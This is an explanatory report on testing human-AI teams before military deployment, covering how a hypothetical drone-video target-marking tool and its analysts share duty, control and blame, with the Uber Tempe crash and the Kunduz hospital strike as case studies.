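# Testing human-AI teams for responsibility risks before military deployment

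## What military testers do, and what changes when people work with AI

Defence organisations use test and evaluation, a planned programme of trials and analysis, to learn what a system can do and decide whether to buy or field it. Armed forces test radios and aircraft this way, and now also artificial intelligence. People who work with AI usually remain answerable for the result, even when the machine does most of the looking and sorting. This can create responsibility risks, which are roughly mismatches between what people must answer for and what they could know and control. For example, an operator may have to answer for something they could neither see nor stop. Specialists in human factors have long tested how well people can use equipment, and their methods offer a way to look for these risks before a system reaches the field.

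### How armed forces test equipment

In test and evaluation, testers collect data and then compare it with the performance that the buyers expected, so that someone can decide what happens next. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the department has traditionally organised this work.

Developmental testing takes place during design, while changes are still cheap. Engineers test components, then hardware and software together, and check the results against the contract. Operational testing checks whether the system works in use, by having representative users operate it on missions as close to combat as testers can make them. For aircraft, these have been separate phases. A design moves to operational testing only after it passes developmental testing, and a failure in either phase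 sends it back to the engineers. The National Academies concluded that this separation worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. Developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions in the field change, and each new version needs a fresh evaluation.

A written test strategy, often called a test and evaluation master plan, coordinates the trials. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, lists the minimum contents of this document, which include the objectives and metrics of each test phase, the criteria for entering and leaving it, the data required for each programme decision and the source of funding. A risk left out of the strategy therefore has no metric or budget.

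Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use equipment, and how to design it for them. Human systems integration is the wider effort to manage human factors, staffing, training and safety in a programme from the early designs onward. The US Air Force focused heavily on the subject after the Vietnam War, when poor cockpit design had limited performance, according to the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), another chapter of the same study. Half a century later, the study's committee found that the service still had no standard, repeatable way to measure how well people and systems work together.

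### When a person and an AI system form a team

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions for a team: the person and the machine pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and they coordinate their actions. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's AI office used the same conditions in its 2024 framework for testing such teams. All three conditions must hold, so many people use AI without being in a team with it. For example, a rescuer and a robot that each search their own half of a disaster area share a goal and both change the situation, but they are not a team because they don't coordinate.

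The discussion below uses one invented example. An army is considering a tool that scans live drone video and marks vehicles that may be hostile. An analyst checks the marks against the video and can remove marks or add marks for vehicles the tool missed. A commander then approves or refuses a strike based on the analyst's report. The example does not refer to a real product, but the National Academies list target identification among the main military uses of AI.

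The marking tool might not qualify as a teammate under a strict definition. Wojton and colleagues class a machine as a tool if it handles inputs instead of goals, needs direct instruction and performs only the functions people assign it, and a simple marking aid comes close to that description. But the tool in the example also determines, unprompted, where the analyst looks next, and the same briefing lists the possibility that a machine may implicitly give the human tasks as one of the complications of teams. It seems reasonable to treat the arrangement as a team for testing purposes. The label matters little, because the analyst's checking affects the outcome either way and a test that leaves it out will get the outcome wrong.

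### Why a better algorithm can make a worse team

Suppose the army is choosing between two designs. The algorithm in Design A classifies 95% of vehicles correctly, but the screen shows analysts little more than the algorithm's mark. Analysts correct only 10% of the algorithm's errors and overturn 3% of its right answers. The algorithm in Design B classifies only 90% of vehicles correctly, but its screen makes doubtful cases easy to inspect, so analysts correct 70% of the errors and overturn 1% of the right answers.

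Let *a* be the share of vehicles that the algorithm gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the analyst corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the analyst overturns. The team is right when the algorithm was right and the analyst left the answer alone, or when the algorithm was wrong and the analyst fixed it:

team reliability = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The result for Design A is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9265, or 92.65%. The result for Design B is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.961, or 96.1%.

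| Out of 10,000 vehicles | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Right answers that the analyst overturns | 285 | 90 |
| Algorithm wrong | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors that the analyst corrects | 50 | 700 |
| Team right | 9,265 | 9,610 |
| Team wrong | 735 | 390 |

An army that tested only the algorithms would buy Design A, and would get nearly twice as many wrong answers in the field as with Design B. It would even do better to use Design A's algorithm without the analyst, since the algorithm scores 95% by itself and the team scores less. For the team to match the algorithm alone, the analyst would have to correct 57% of the algorithm's errors, to make up for the right answers they change to wrong ones. To match Design B, they would have to correct 79%.

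As algorithms improve, analysts must catch a larger share of the errors to add any benefit. If an algorithm is right 99% of the time and an analyst overturns only one in a hundred of its right answers, the analyst must catch more than 99% of its errors to improve overall accuracy. This is not a reason to stop checking, but "a human will check it" is a claim about performance that can be false.

The comparison between a 95% and a 90% system comes from *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), the paper of a session at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit in Seoul. The paper makes the comparison without a calculation, so the analysts' correction rates here are invented for illustration. Real rates would also change over time. The National Academies expect people to hand more of the work to a machine as they grow more confident in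 it. If they do, an analyst's correction rate in the first week would be a poor guide to the rate in the sixth month.

A single accuracy percentage, whether for the team or the algorithm, also hides which kinds of error were made. If only 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are hostile, a tool that never marks anything is right 99% of the time but misses all 100. The percentage also gives a missed enemy and a wrongly marked civilian lorry equal weight, although no commander would. Testers therefore need a count of each kind of error as well as the total.

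Helmer and colleagues also point out that many military systems rely on a human to step in and fix the machine's errors, yet testers generally do not check that assumption effectively. Testers also often ignore the possibility that the human will overrule a machine that was right. In the formula's terms, they measure *a* thoroughly but guess at *c* and *o*. This is partly because an algorithm can run through vast numbers of test cases, while a trial with people may have only tens of participants.

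The problem is older than AI. Operators have always surprised designers by using equipment in unforeseen ways or leaving it switched off. Helmer and colleagues think AI may make these difficulties worse without changing the purpose of testing. The National Academies add that constant human effort has long made up for military systems that were not ready for people to use. If so, some older systems passed their tests because their crews compensated for the systems' shortcomings.

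A simulation by Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), described in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, provides evidence that the arrangement of people and machines matters, apart from the quality of either. It modelled a robot vehicle crossing a mined road network. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear, and a human or an AI then chooses the route. The AI is fast but its performance varies a good deal with the terrain, while the human is slower and steadier. The researchers varied who did which task and who could overrule whom. In one version a human had to approve the AI's classifications, in another the human could veto a route but did not have to act, and in a third the AI could override the human when it was clearly more confident. They recorded travel time, classification errors and the number of bombs the vehicle hit.

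Varying only how the human was involved changed the results significantly, even though technical performance stayed constant. The mixed arrangements' results did not fall neatly between the all-human and all-AI results, so a tester cannot measure the human and the AI separately and assume that the team will perform somewhere in between. Using a larger map with the same density of bombs also changed how some arrangements performed relative to others.

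All the humans in this study were simulated and followed rules that the researchers wrote. For example, the approver trusted the AI a little more after each correct call and much less after a bomb. The result shows that the arrangement can matter a great deal, but not how much it would matter with real soldiers. It agrees with the view of Wojton and colleagues that knowing about the individual members is not enough to predict how a team will perform.

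Defence organisations have started to ask for the right comparison, which is between humans alone, AI alone and the two together. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, sought a system that would test all three on the same missions, according to Peck (2026), *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. Design A would fail such a test immediately. The Department of Defense's rules for operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), already require an evaluation of the human-machine team, although the manual's glossary still defines accuracy for an AI-enabled system as the model's share of correct predictions. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still describes its models and measures of teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

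### What a team's score leaves out

Even if the instruments were mature and the army had established beyond doubt that Design B gets 96.1% of vehicles right with real analysts under realistic conditions, the analyst would still miss 300 of the algorithm's errors in 10,000 vehicles. Those errors might be scattered through clear footage, where the analyst missed them through haste or boredom. Or they might all involve vehicles under trees, where nothing in the video would lead anyone to doubt the algorithm's mark. The score is 96.1% in both cases. In the second, an army that makes the analyst answerable for catching the tool's mistakes has given them a duty that nobody could perform, and the design would still pass the performance test.

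The score also doesn't show whether the commander saw the video and weighed the analyst's doubts, or had only a few seconds and a one-word confirmation. It doesn't measure how the work feels to the people doing it, either. An analyst who has confirmed several hundred marks in a row may no longer experience the next confirmation as their own decision, and may still be right at the usual rate. Wojton and colleagues warn that mission outcomes alone do not reveal a team's vulnerabilities. This warning applies especially here, because a run of successful missions gives nobody a reason to ask who would have answered for a failure.

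Existing guidance touches on responsibility risks. Michael Boardman, one of Helmer's colleagues, argued in Seoul that because accountability rests on the human user, testing must cover that user's training, understanding of the system and ability to intervene meaningfully. The Department of Defense manual has testers consider five ethical principles, the first of which is "responsible", and refers them to a separate toolkit for the specifics. Among the team measures that Wojton and colleagues collected, the closest is role clarity, which is whether team members know their roles and duties. The analyst watching the trees would do well on this measure because they know exactly what their duty is, even though they have no means of carrying it out.

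## What counts as a responsibility risk

The word "responsible" has too many everyday meanings to help a tester find cases like the analyst's, who was watching the trees. It can describe the person who caused a death, the person whose job was to prevent it, or the person who goes to prison for it.

### Five kinds of responsibility

In July 2023, four British research teams that study responsibility for autonomous systems met in Edinburgh and drew up a joint declaration, which provides a shared vocabulary but has no official force. According to RAi UK's introductory page, *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*, the declaration records common ground between computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and others, and does not necessarily represent the wider research programme the teams belonged to.

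The declaration distinguishes five kinds of responsibility. Devitt (2022) adopts them in a revised version of *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a chapter on who answers for civilian harm when people fight alongside AI. Devitt calls good soldiers "cooked" when their own military has put them in an untenable position.

Suppose the tool in the drone example marks a civilian lorry as hostile, the analyst confirms the mark, and the commander approves a strike that kills the driver. The five kinds raise different questions about this case.

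| Kind | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made this happen? | The wrong mark, the confirmation and the approval all contributed |
| Moral | Who is answerable for it? | It depends on what each person knew and could do |
| Legal | Who is liable? | A court or a military inquiry would decide |
| Role | Whose duty was it to act? | The analyst's, if the procedure says to check every mark |
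| Virtue | How trustworthy is this person or organisation? | It depends partly on how honestly the army investigates its errors |

Testers deal mostly with role and moral responsibility. An army defines roles before anyone is harmed and can change them after a bad trial. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the debate about AI concentrates on who is the author of an action and liable for it, and to some extent on who must justify it. Duties of care get less attention although, unlike the others, they apply before an accident.

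The researchers behind the declaration also treat responsibility as a relation between people rather than a property of one person. A test plan should therefore record whom each person answers to and for what. The analyst answers to the commander for the marks. The commander answers to superiors for the strike, and arguably to the people under the drone.

### When a person can fairly answer for a decision

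Devitt takes three conditions for moral responsibility from the philosopher Matthew Talbert. A person needs agency, meaning that the decision is theirs to make. They also need to know the circumstances and be able to act on what they decide.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The analyst watching the trees is free to remove a mark and has a working button for it, but nothing in the video shows that the mark is wrong. Another analyst might spot the error but send a correction that reaches the commander after the missile has left, which is a failure of capacity. A third might see the error in time but have little agency because superiors treat every removed mark as disobedience, even if the manual allows analysts to remove marks.

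Devitt adds that people who act in ignorance are still blameworthy if they kept themselves uninformed. For example, an analyst who closes the video window and confirms marks straight from a list cannot use the excuse that they never saw the lorry.

Devitt also distinguishes recklessness, in which someone foresees a harm and does nothing, from negligence, in which they fail to consider a probable harm. Testing can move an organisation from negligence to recklessness. If a trial shows how often analysts miss the algorithm's errors and an army then fields the tool without changing anything, the army can no longer claim those misses were unforeseen.

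### Four things that can come apart

The conditions above describe what a person could do. Three other things can differ from it, which gives a tester four things to compare:

- the responsibility that the organisation formally assigns to a person
- what that person could in fact know and control
- the responsibility that the person feels
- the blame that others would give them after a failure

Devitt's chapter discusses all four in different places, and this report groups them together. A responsibility risk exists when the duty a person has, the responsibility they feel or the blame they receive differs significantly from what they could know and control.

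Each item needs its own evidence. Procedures and job descriptions show what the army has assigned, and trials show what people could know and control. Only the operators can report what they feel, and finding out whom other people would blame requires studying those people.

A moral crumple zone forms when an operator's duty and blame exceed their knowledge and control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Devitt writes that such operators may understand the situation perfectly well and still feel like a cog in a machine. Or they may lack awareness because they had to decide too fast, had the wrong information or were slow to step in on a system they had learned to trust.

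Moral disengagement occurs when people feel less responsible than their knowledge and control justify. For example, an analyst may stop experiencing confirmations as their own decisions, even though they could still catch the errors. Devitt suggests that such an operator may still perceive what is on the screen without working out what it means. Commanders can disengage too. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns that layers of computation and confidence scores can let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own responsibility.

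The opposite error is an overdeveloped sense of responsibility, in which people take on more responsibility than their part in a large system warrants. Devitt links this to moral injury, the lasting harm that can follow when someone takes part in what they believe is wrong. Devitt places healthy moral engagement between the two extremes, as Aristotle placed virtues between vices.

Devitt's "extreme moral witness" belongs near this end. This is an operator who intensely experiences a target's humanity, feels emotionally connected to them and finds that harming them challenges the operator's own moral beliefs. Careful oversight can create this problem, because an analyst may have to watch a man with his children for days to confirm that he is a legitimate target. Working remotely does not guarantee detachment, although Devitt notes that most remote pilots suffer neither moral injury nor post-traumatic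 stress disorder.

Witnesses do not fit the scheme well. An analyst who watches a man for days and then sees him die may judge their own part in it quite accurately and still suffer. Others suffer because they believe their own military let them down. Testers should therefore record distressing exposure as a risk in itself, as well as looking for people who overrate their responsibility.

A mismatch can also occur higher up, when the people with the most control get the least blame. Devitt fears that those who create, deploy and maintain a system will face little accountability while society punishes its operators. In the drone example, an official might know about the problem with trees, accept the tool anyway and never appear in the inquiry. A tester who studies only the analyst and the commander will miss this mismatch.

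### The Uber crash in Arizona

Devitt uses a civilian accident as a warning for soldiers who will work with autonomous systems. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A single employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking would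 only make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator instead. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference.

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash. (Her lawyers disputed part of this, and said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone.)

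On those findings, Vasquez met the three conditions to a considerable degree. Nobody made her look at the phone. She did not know Herzberg was there, but only because she was not looking, and an attentive person would have had time to act. If a moral crumple zone requires that the operator had little power to prevent the failure, this case is not a clear example.

Uber also had a great deal of control. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras in the cars filmed its operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the video, even though the reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It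 also noted that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable.

The legal outcome differs from Devitt's account, in which a judge found the operator, Vasquez, solely liable and entirely blameworthy. Devitt cites an article from March 2019, when no court had made such a finding. That month a county prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the case to another office to consider charges. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records that she waived a trial, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

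No court ever divided the blame between the operator and the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer 2019), but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. At her hearing, the prosecutor argued from role responsibility, saying that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with only one person in the car an accident was "not a question of if but when", an argument about what people can realistically do. The NTSB, which investigated the accident, had not addressed the guilt of either the operator or the company because its rules confine it to causes.

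Devitt's underlying point still holds after the correction. Uber expected a person to sit alone for hundreds of miles, watching a machine that rarely failed, and to stay alert throughout. The figure of two to four seconds applies to an operator who is already attentive. It doesn't measure how many people would still be attentive after months in the job. Similarly, a ten-minute trial can show that drone analysts can catch a certain kind of error, but an army that makes them answerable for catching it on every shift needs to know how well they catch it at the end of a long shift.

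### The strike on the Kunduz hospital

In 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Devitt presents the aftermath as a military example of a moral crumple zone, in which personnel took the punishment while nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the human and technical systems behind the strike.

The details that Devitt quotes from Jessica Donati's book *Eagle Down* fit this description only partly. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 people involved, with measures ranging from retraining and letters of reprimand to removal from command. Those disciplined included a general as well as operators, namely the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground. But Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible for the deaths, and according to Donati it never got an answer.

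A list of punishments is evidence only of who was blamed. To call the gunship's crew a moral crumple zone, we would need to know what they could see that night, what others had told them about the building and whether they could check it. Devitt's chapter doesn't supply these facts, so Kunduz is a weaker illustration than it first appears. The case does show how hard it can be to establish afterwards who was ultimately responsible. An army can deal with part of that problem in advance by recording who accepted each known fault in a system and why.

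### Feeling responsible and being responsible

A soldier can feel nothing and be fully responsible, or feel crushing guilt about something nobody could have prevented, so no interview with an operator can establish who was answerable for a strike. Feelings might therefore seem to have no place in a test for responsibility risks.

Operators' feelings are still worth measuring because guilt can harm them, and an analyst who no longer regards the decision as theirs may check the tool's output less carefully. Devitt suggests that operators may feel more responsible when they distrust the automation and less when they defer to it, but offers this as a possibility for researchers to examine. If this is right, a drop in felt responsibility could be an early sign that analysts have stopped correcting the tool.

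Distinguishing between feeling responsible and having control also helps avoid a bad remedy. An army that finds its analysts disengaged could train them to believe that every strike is theirs. They would feel more responsible but still see no more under the trees than before. The training would replace disengagement with misplaced guilt, and might make the analysts readier to accept blame that belongs elsewhere.

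### Whether AI leaves a gap in responsibility

A deeper objection is that some AI errors may have no right person to hold responsible. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson cites Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow for the argument that when a weapon acts with no human involved, in principle nobody is responsible for what it does. If so, testers searching for mismatches would sometimes be looking for a responsible person who does not exist.

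Simpson disagrees, arguing that someone is always responsible, whether an individual or an organisation, and above all those who authorise a system and regulate its use. But responsibility does not imply blame. If using a weapon was proportionate and posed less risk to civilians than fighting without it, and that risk was as low as the technology allowed, then a mistaken killing may be a tragedy for which nobody deserves blame.

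Having a human in the loop does not rule out a responsibility risk. Simpson imagines a ship's defensive gun that must engage 1,000 targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to permit it. The operator formally approves every shot but has neither the time nor the awareness to decide anything. A military that uses such an arrangement to shift liability onto the operator has designed a moral crumple zone in advance, and Simpson calls this use exploitative.

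Simpson extends the argument to commanders who receive advice from AI. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it calculated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Military AI may produce plans that are just as strange and just as good. A commander cannot judge such a plan by ordinary military principles, because it violates them, and knows only how reliable the system has been in general. Simpson concludes that a commander who uses an approved system as directed deserves neither blame nor praise for following its advice, and that responsibility moves to the institutions that approved the system.

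Filler agrees that there is no inherent responsibility gap, but he attributes any gap that does arise to an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. In his view, acting on an algorithm's output without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. He compares the commander to a US Navy captain, who answers for a collision even if she was asleep when it happened.

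If responsibility should track control, then control has to include what people could do beforehand. The captain controlled nothing at the time, but she had had months to train the crew and set the standing orders. Filler's point is that the Navy removes captains who fail to build an organisation that can act responsibly without them. An analyst who receives a finished tool and procedure never had that kind of control.

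The disagreement between Simpson and Filler depends on whether the commander can question what the machine recommends. Filler holds that nobody may ethically use a system that people cannot reliably understand in its context. Simpson expects militaries to gain their greatest advantage from advice that nobody can fully check. The issue is easier for the marking tool, because a commander can ask the analyst to look at the video again. A trial can measure whether commanders have time to ask and whether a second look finds the errors.

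Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further and argues that responsibility can remain clear with no human in the loop. If people set limits in advance on where and how a weapon operates and what it may attack, its actions extend their will. Wood compares this to a smart thermostat. Someone sets it for their own comfort, forgetting that a visitor with a medical condition is coming, and the cold makes the visitor ill. The thermostat was under control throughout, and the mistake was made by the person who set it.

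This seems right, but the three conditions still apply earlier, when the limits are set. Whoever sets the limits must know how the system behaves within them and must be free to tighten them. A commander who hasn't been told that the marking tool fails under trees won't know to exclude woodland. Wood also assumes that everyone involved acts in good faith and tries to obey the law, but even a law-abiding army may find it convenient to leave an operator with the blame.

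### What a tester has to settle

Testers can leave legal liability to lawyers. They also don't need to decide whether a responsibility gap exists, because it is wrong either way to blame an analyst for an error that nobody in that position could have seen. Nor do they need to decide whether an organisation can be a moral agent. Devitt, following the political scientist Neta Crawford, assumes that it can, while critics reply that organisations feel no guilt or shame. Either way, a test report can name the office that accepted a fault.

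Devitt thinks each military should decide how strongly its operators ought to experience the humanity of their targets, though building a system without considering this would be negligent. Testers need the army's answer before they can say whether an analyst is too detached or too exposed, and they should not invent one themselves.

Testers have to settle what "could know and control" means before the trial. A sensible standard would be what a typical trained operator achieves at a normal workload, late in a normal shift. If the standard were the performance of the most alert analyst on a quiet morning, almost any duty would look fair. Testers must also look at each decision separately, including those someone made months earlier when setting the tool's limits.

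The invented figures for Design B illustrate such a finding. Analysts caught 700 of the algorithm's 1,000 errors. Suppose they caught 675 of the 750 errors over open ground (90%) but only 25 of the 250 under trees (10%). The procedure makes them answerable for all 1,000. If the testers then confirm that the video gave no usable sign of the errors under trees, the army has three honest options. It can give the analysts a second sensor, bar strikes that rely on the tool's marks in woodland, or take the duty to catch these errors away from the analysts and record who accepts the remaining risk.

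## Screening the design before anyone is tested

An army can find some mismatches between duty and control in the design documents, before it has a working tool or a trained analyst. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, treats early work on human-machine teaming as critical to avoiding costly rework. If a design review shows that analysts won't be able to check marks under trees, the army can still add a sensor, but once it has bought the tools, it may just add a warning to the manual.

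Testers can use three desk methods. They first use function allocation to set out who is responsible for what, then failure analysis to trace a single error through the team, and finally a workplace safety scorecard to look for harm to the operators.

### Who does each task and who answers for it

Function allocation means deciding whether a person or a machine does each task, who has authority over it, and who answers for it. Singh and Szajnfarber, who ran the simulation of the mined road network, treat it as one half of a system's architecture and the relationship between the person and the AI as the other. A driver, for example, can hand part of the driving to adaptive cruise control, or hand over all the driving and only monitor.

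They suggest asking whose action is strictly necessary to complete the loop. A policy that a human must have supervisory authority over deadly force doesn't answer this question. The AI could offer one plan for a person to approve, or several for a person to choose from, and both designs would comply. In the drone example, a mark might reach the commander only after the analyst confirms it, or it might go through unless the analyst removes it. In the second design, nobody could tell from the records whether the analyst agreed with a mark or was too busy to look at it.

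Testers should list every task, including those that people finish months before a mission. For each task, they should ask whether the person who answers for it could see a failure in time and stop it. They should also look for people who control a task but don't answer for it. The table below applies these checks to the marking tool, using an invented first draft of the army's procedures.

| Task | Who does it | Who can change or stop it | Who answers for it | Mismatch |
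|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set where the army may use the tool | Programme office | Programme office | Nobody named | Control without responsibility |
| Mark vehicles over open ground | Tool | Analyst | Analyst | None at a normal workload |
| Mark vehicles under trees | Tool | Analyst, on paper | Analyst | The video gives no sign of an error |
| Find vehicles that the tool missed | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | Checking marks leaves little time to search |
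| Approve or refuse a strike | Commander | Commander | Commander | The commander sees a report but no video |
| Call off an approved strike | Commander | Commander | Commander and analyst | The analyst has no direct line to the commander |
| Update the algorithm | Developer | Programme office | Nobody named | Nobody tells the analyst that the tool's errors have changed |

The row on trees describes what could become a moral crumple zone. The programme office has control but no duty, which the army can begin to fix by naming someone to hold that duty. Testers would have missed the problem with trees if they had entered "mark vehicles" as a single task, because the analyst has both the duty and the formal authority to remove marks. A task is therefore worth splitting wherever the conditions change what a person can see or do.

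The method has two main limits. First, the table records what the procedures prescribe, but analysts under pressure may not follow them and may, for example, confirm marks in batches. Second, it doesn't show how long a check takes, or whether two people who share the duty to call off a strike will each wait for the other. Testers should fill it in with people who have done similar work, since they are more likely to know where practice differs from the manual.

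### How one wrong mark gets through

Testers also need to know how an error passes from one member of the team to the next. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps for the design stage. ("Left shifting" means moving tests and analysis to an earlier point in a project.)

1. Draw the team's work as a diagram with a lane for each member. The person and the machine each go through their own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds.
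2. Find every arrow that crosses from one lane to another, where one member's output becomes something that another must observe.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures for each of these arrows.
4. Restate the relevant failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate this on an imaginary AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. One possible failure is that the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation in time. The causes could include unusual data, or a recommendation that keeps changing because of small changes in the input. If this failure happens repeatedly, the controller may start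 to ignore the AI, or may follow it without understanding it.

Suppose the civilian lorry in the drone example is parked under trees when the tool marks it as hostile. The diagram needs three lanes, for the tool, the analyst and the commander. The first arrow to examine runs from the tool to the analyst, where the mark appears on the screen. Larwood and colleagues provide six questions about a machine's behaviour for this kind of arrow. The answers below are invented.

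| Property | Question | Answer for the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | 90% of the time overall, but nobody has measured it for woodland |
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern? | Yes, a quarter of them occur under trees |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Yes |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output? | Yes, the mark comes and goes as branches move |
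| Uncertainty | Does the system report how confident it is? | No, doubtful and clear cases get the same red box |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually at the edge of the intended conditions? | No, it drops sharply under thick leaves |

Testers should also ask whether the person uses the output as the designer intended. Larwood and colleagues sort the possibilities into use, misuse, abuse and disuse. If the designers meant a mark only as a prompt to look, an analyst who confirms one without a clear view of the lorry is misusing the tool. But if the screen offers only "confirm" and "remove", and the procedure requires an answer for every mark, classing this as misuse would blame the analyst for a fault in the design. Whenever testers record a case of misuse, they should also record what else the person could have done.

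In the fourth step, the testers might describe the failure as the tool marking a half-hidden civilian lorry as hostile and displaying the mark as if the view were clear. They might trace this back to too few wooded scenes in the training data and no rule against using the tool in woodland. Tracing it forwards, they find that the analyst confirms the mark with little else to go on, and the commander receives what look like two independent judgements.

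In the invented figures for Design B, woodland accounts for a quarter of the algorithm's errors but three quarters of the errors the analyst does not catch. A third button labelled "cannot tell" would help, because the commander would know that nobody had verified the mark. It would also protect the analyst, as long as superiors did not treat frequent use of it as laziness.

Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step, because the step depends on the system. They demonstrate the method only on their imaginary case, so they don't show that it helps engineers find more failures. The method identifies possible failures but not how often each will happen. It also doesn't cover blame, so testers should add a note on who would answer for each failure.

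One suggested remedy is to monitor operators for unusual patterns of accepting the machine's decisions. An army could use a log of these decisions to spot analysts who confirm everything and find out whether they are overloaded. But it could also leave the log unread until a strike goes wrong and then use it against the analyst. The army should decide in advance who will read the log and how often, so that it doesn't neglect the log as Uber neglected its driver videos.

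### A safety scorecard for the operators

Some harms don't require an error. An analyst might spend a year checking marks correctly and still leave the job ill. Civilian safety regulators have more experience with such harms than weapons testers do.

In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence in the workplace*, Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues (2021) describe a scorecard they made for assessing the risks that AI creates for workers. A government centre for workplace safety in New South Wales, Australia, funded the scorecard. The researchers reviewed more than 150 publications, interviewed 30 people from industry, government and research, and held two workshops with 22 participants. They then interviewed 12 people from nine organisations, including AI specialists and staff of organisations using or introducing AI. Finally, they consulted 12 workplace inspectors. They found that employers typically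 did not consider possible harms to workers until the AI was about to be used or was already in use.

The researchers started with Australia's eight ethics principles for AI and grouped them into three risk domains:

- **Human condition** covers wellbeing, human-centred values and fairness.
- **Worker safety** covers privacy, security, reliability and safety.
- **Oversight** covers transparency, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision.

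Users rate the likelihood of each risk from "rare" to "almost certain" and its consequence from "insignificant" to "significant", both on five-level scales. A matrix combines the two ratings into an overall level between low and high. For example, a likely decline in morale and productivity rates as medium-high.

The *AI WHS Scorecard* (2021) includes an example that closely resembles a moral crumple zone. An employee knows that an AI system's forecast is probably wrong but can't change it, and may become stressed and resentful because they could be held accountable for something beyond their control. In another example, an AI system gives a security worker so many false alarms that the worker spends most of the day overriding them. The scorecard rates these cases only to demonstrate how it works.

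Devitt adapts the scorecard by adding military examples to its general risks. One risk is that people use an AI system outside its intended scope. Devitt imagines a tool built to spot civilians passing through an area but then used to target everyone who moves there. Another risk is that staff cannot check an AI system's output, as when they must pass its recommended orders up the chain of command unverified. A third is the loss of human skill. In the drone example, analysts who always start from the tool's marks may get worse at finding the vehicles it misses.

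Devitt does not rate these military risks, and an army couldn't safely use the original scale to rate them. The worst consequence the scale lists for workers is a rise in staff turnover, healthcare costs and compensation claims. The researchers told workshop participants to leave out customers and society at large, so the lorry driver's death would count only through its effects on the army and its staff. An army would need to add harm to civilians, moral injury and unfair blame to the scale.

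The inspectors whom Cebulla and colleagues consulted thought the scorecard was useful but "busy". They considered psychological hazards hard to rate because they rarely have a single cause, and none of the inspectors had yet encountered AI in an inspection. The researchers left trials in organisations to future work. The scorecard is therefore better used as a checklist than as a measurement. An army could have analysts and officers rate the same risks separately, then investigate the ones they disagree about.

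Civilian law has since moved in the same direction. New South Wales passed an act in 2026 that extends workplace safety duties to AI and other digital systems, according to Mondaq's *NSW WHS Laws*.

### What is known about harm to drone crews

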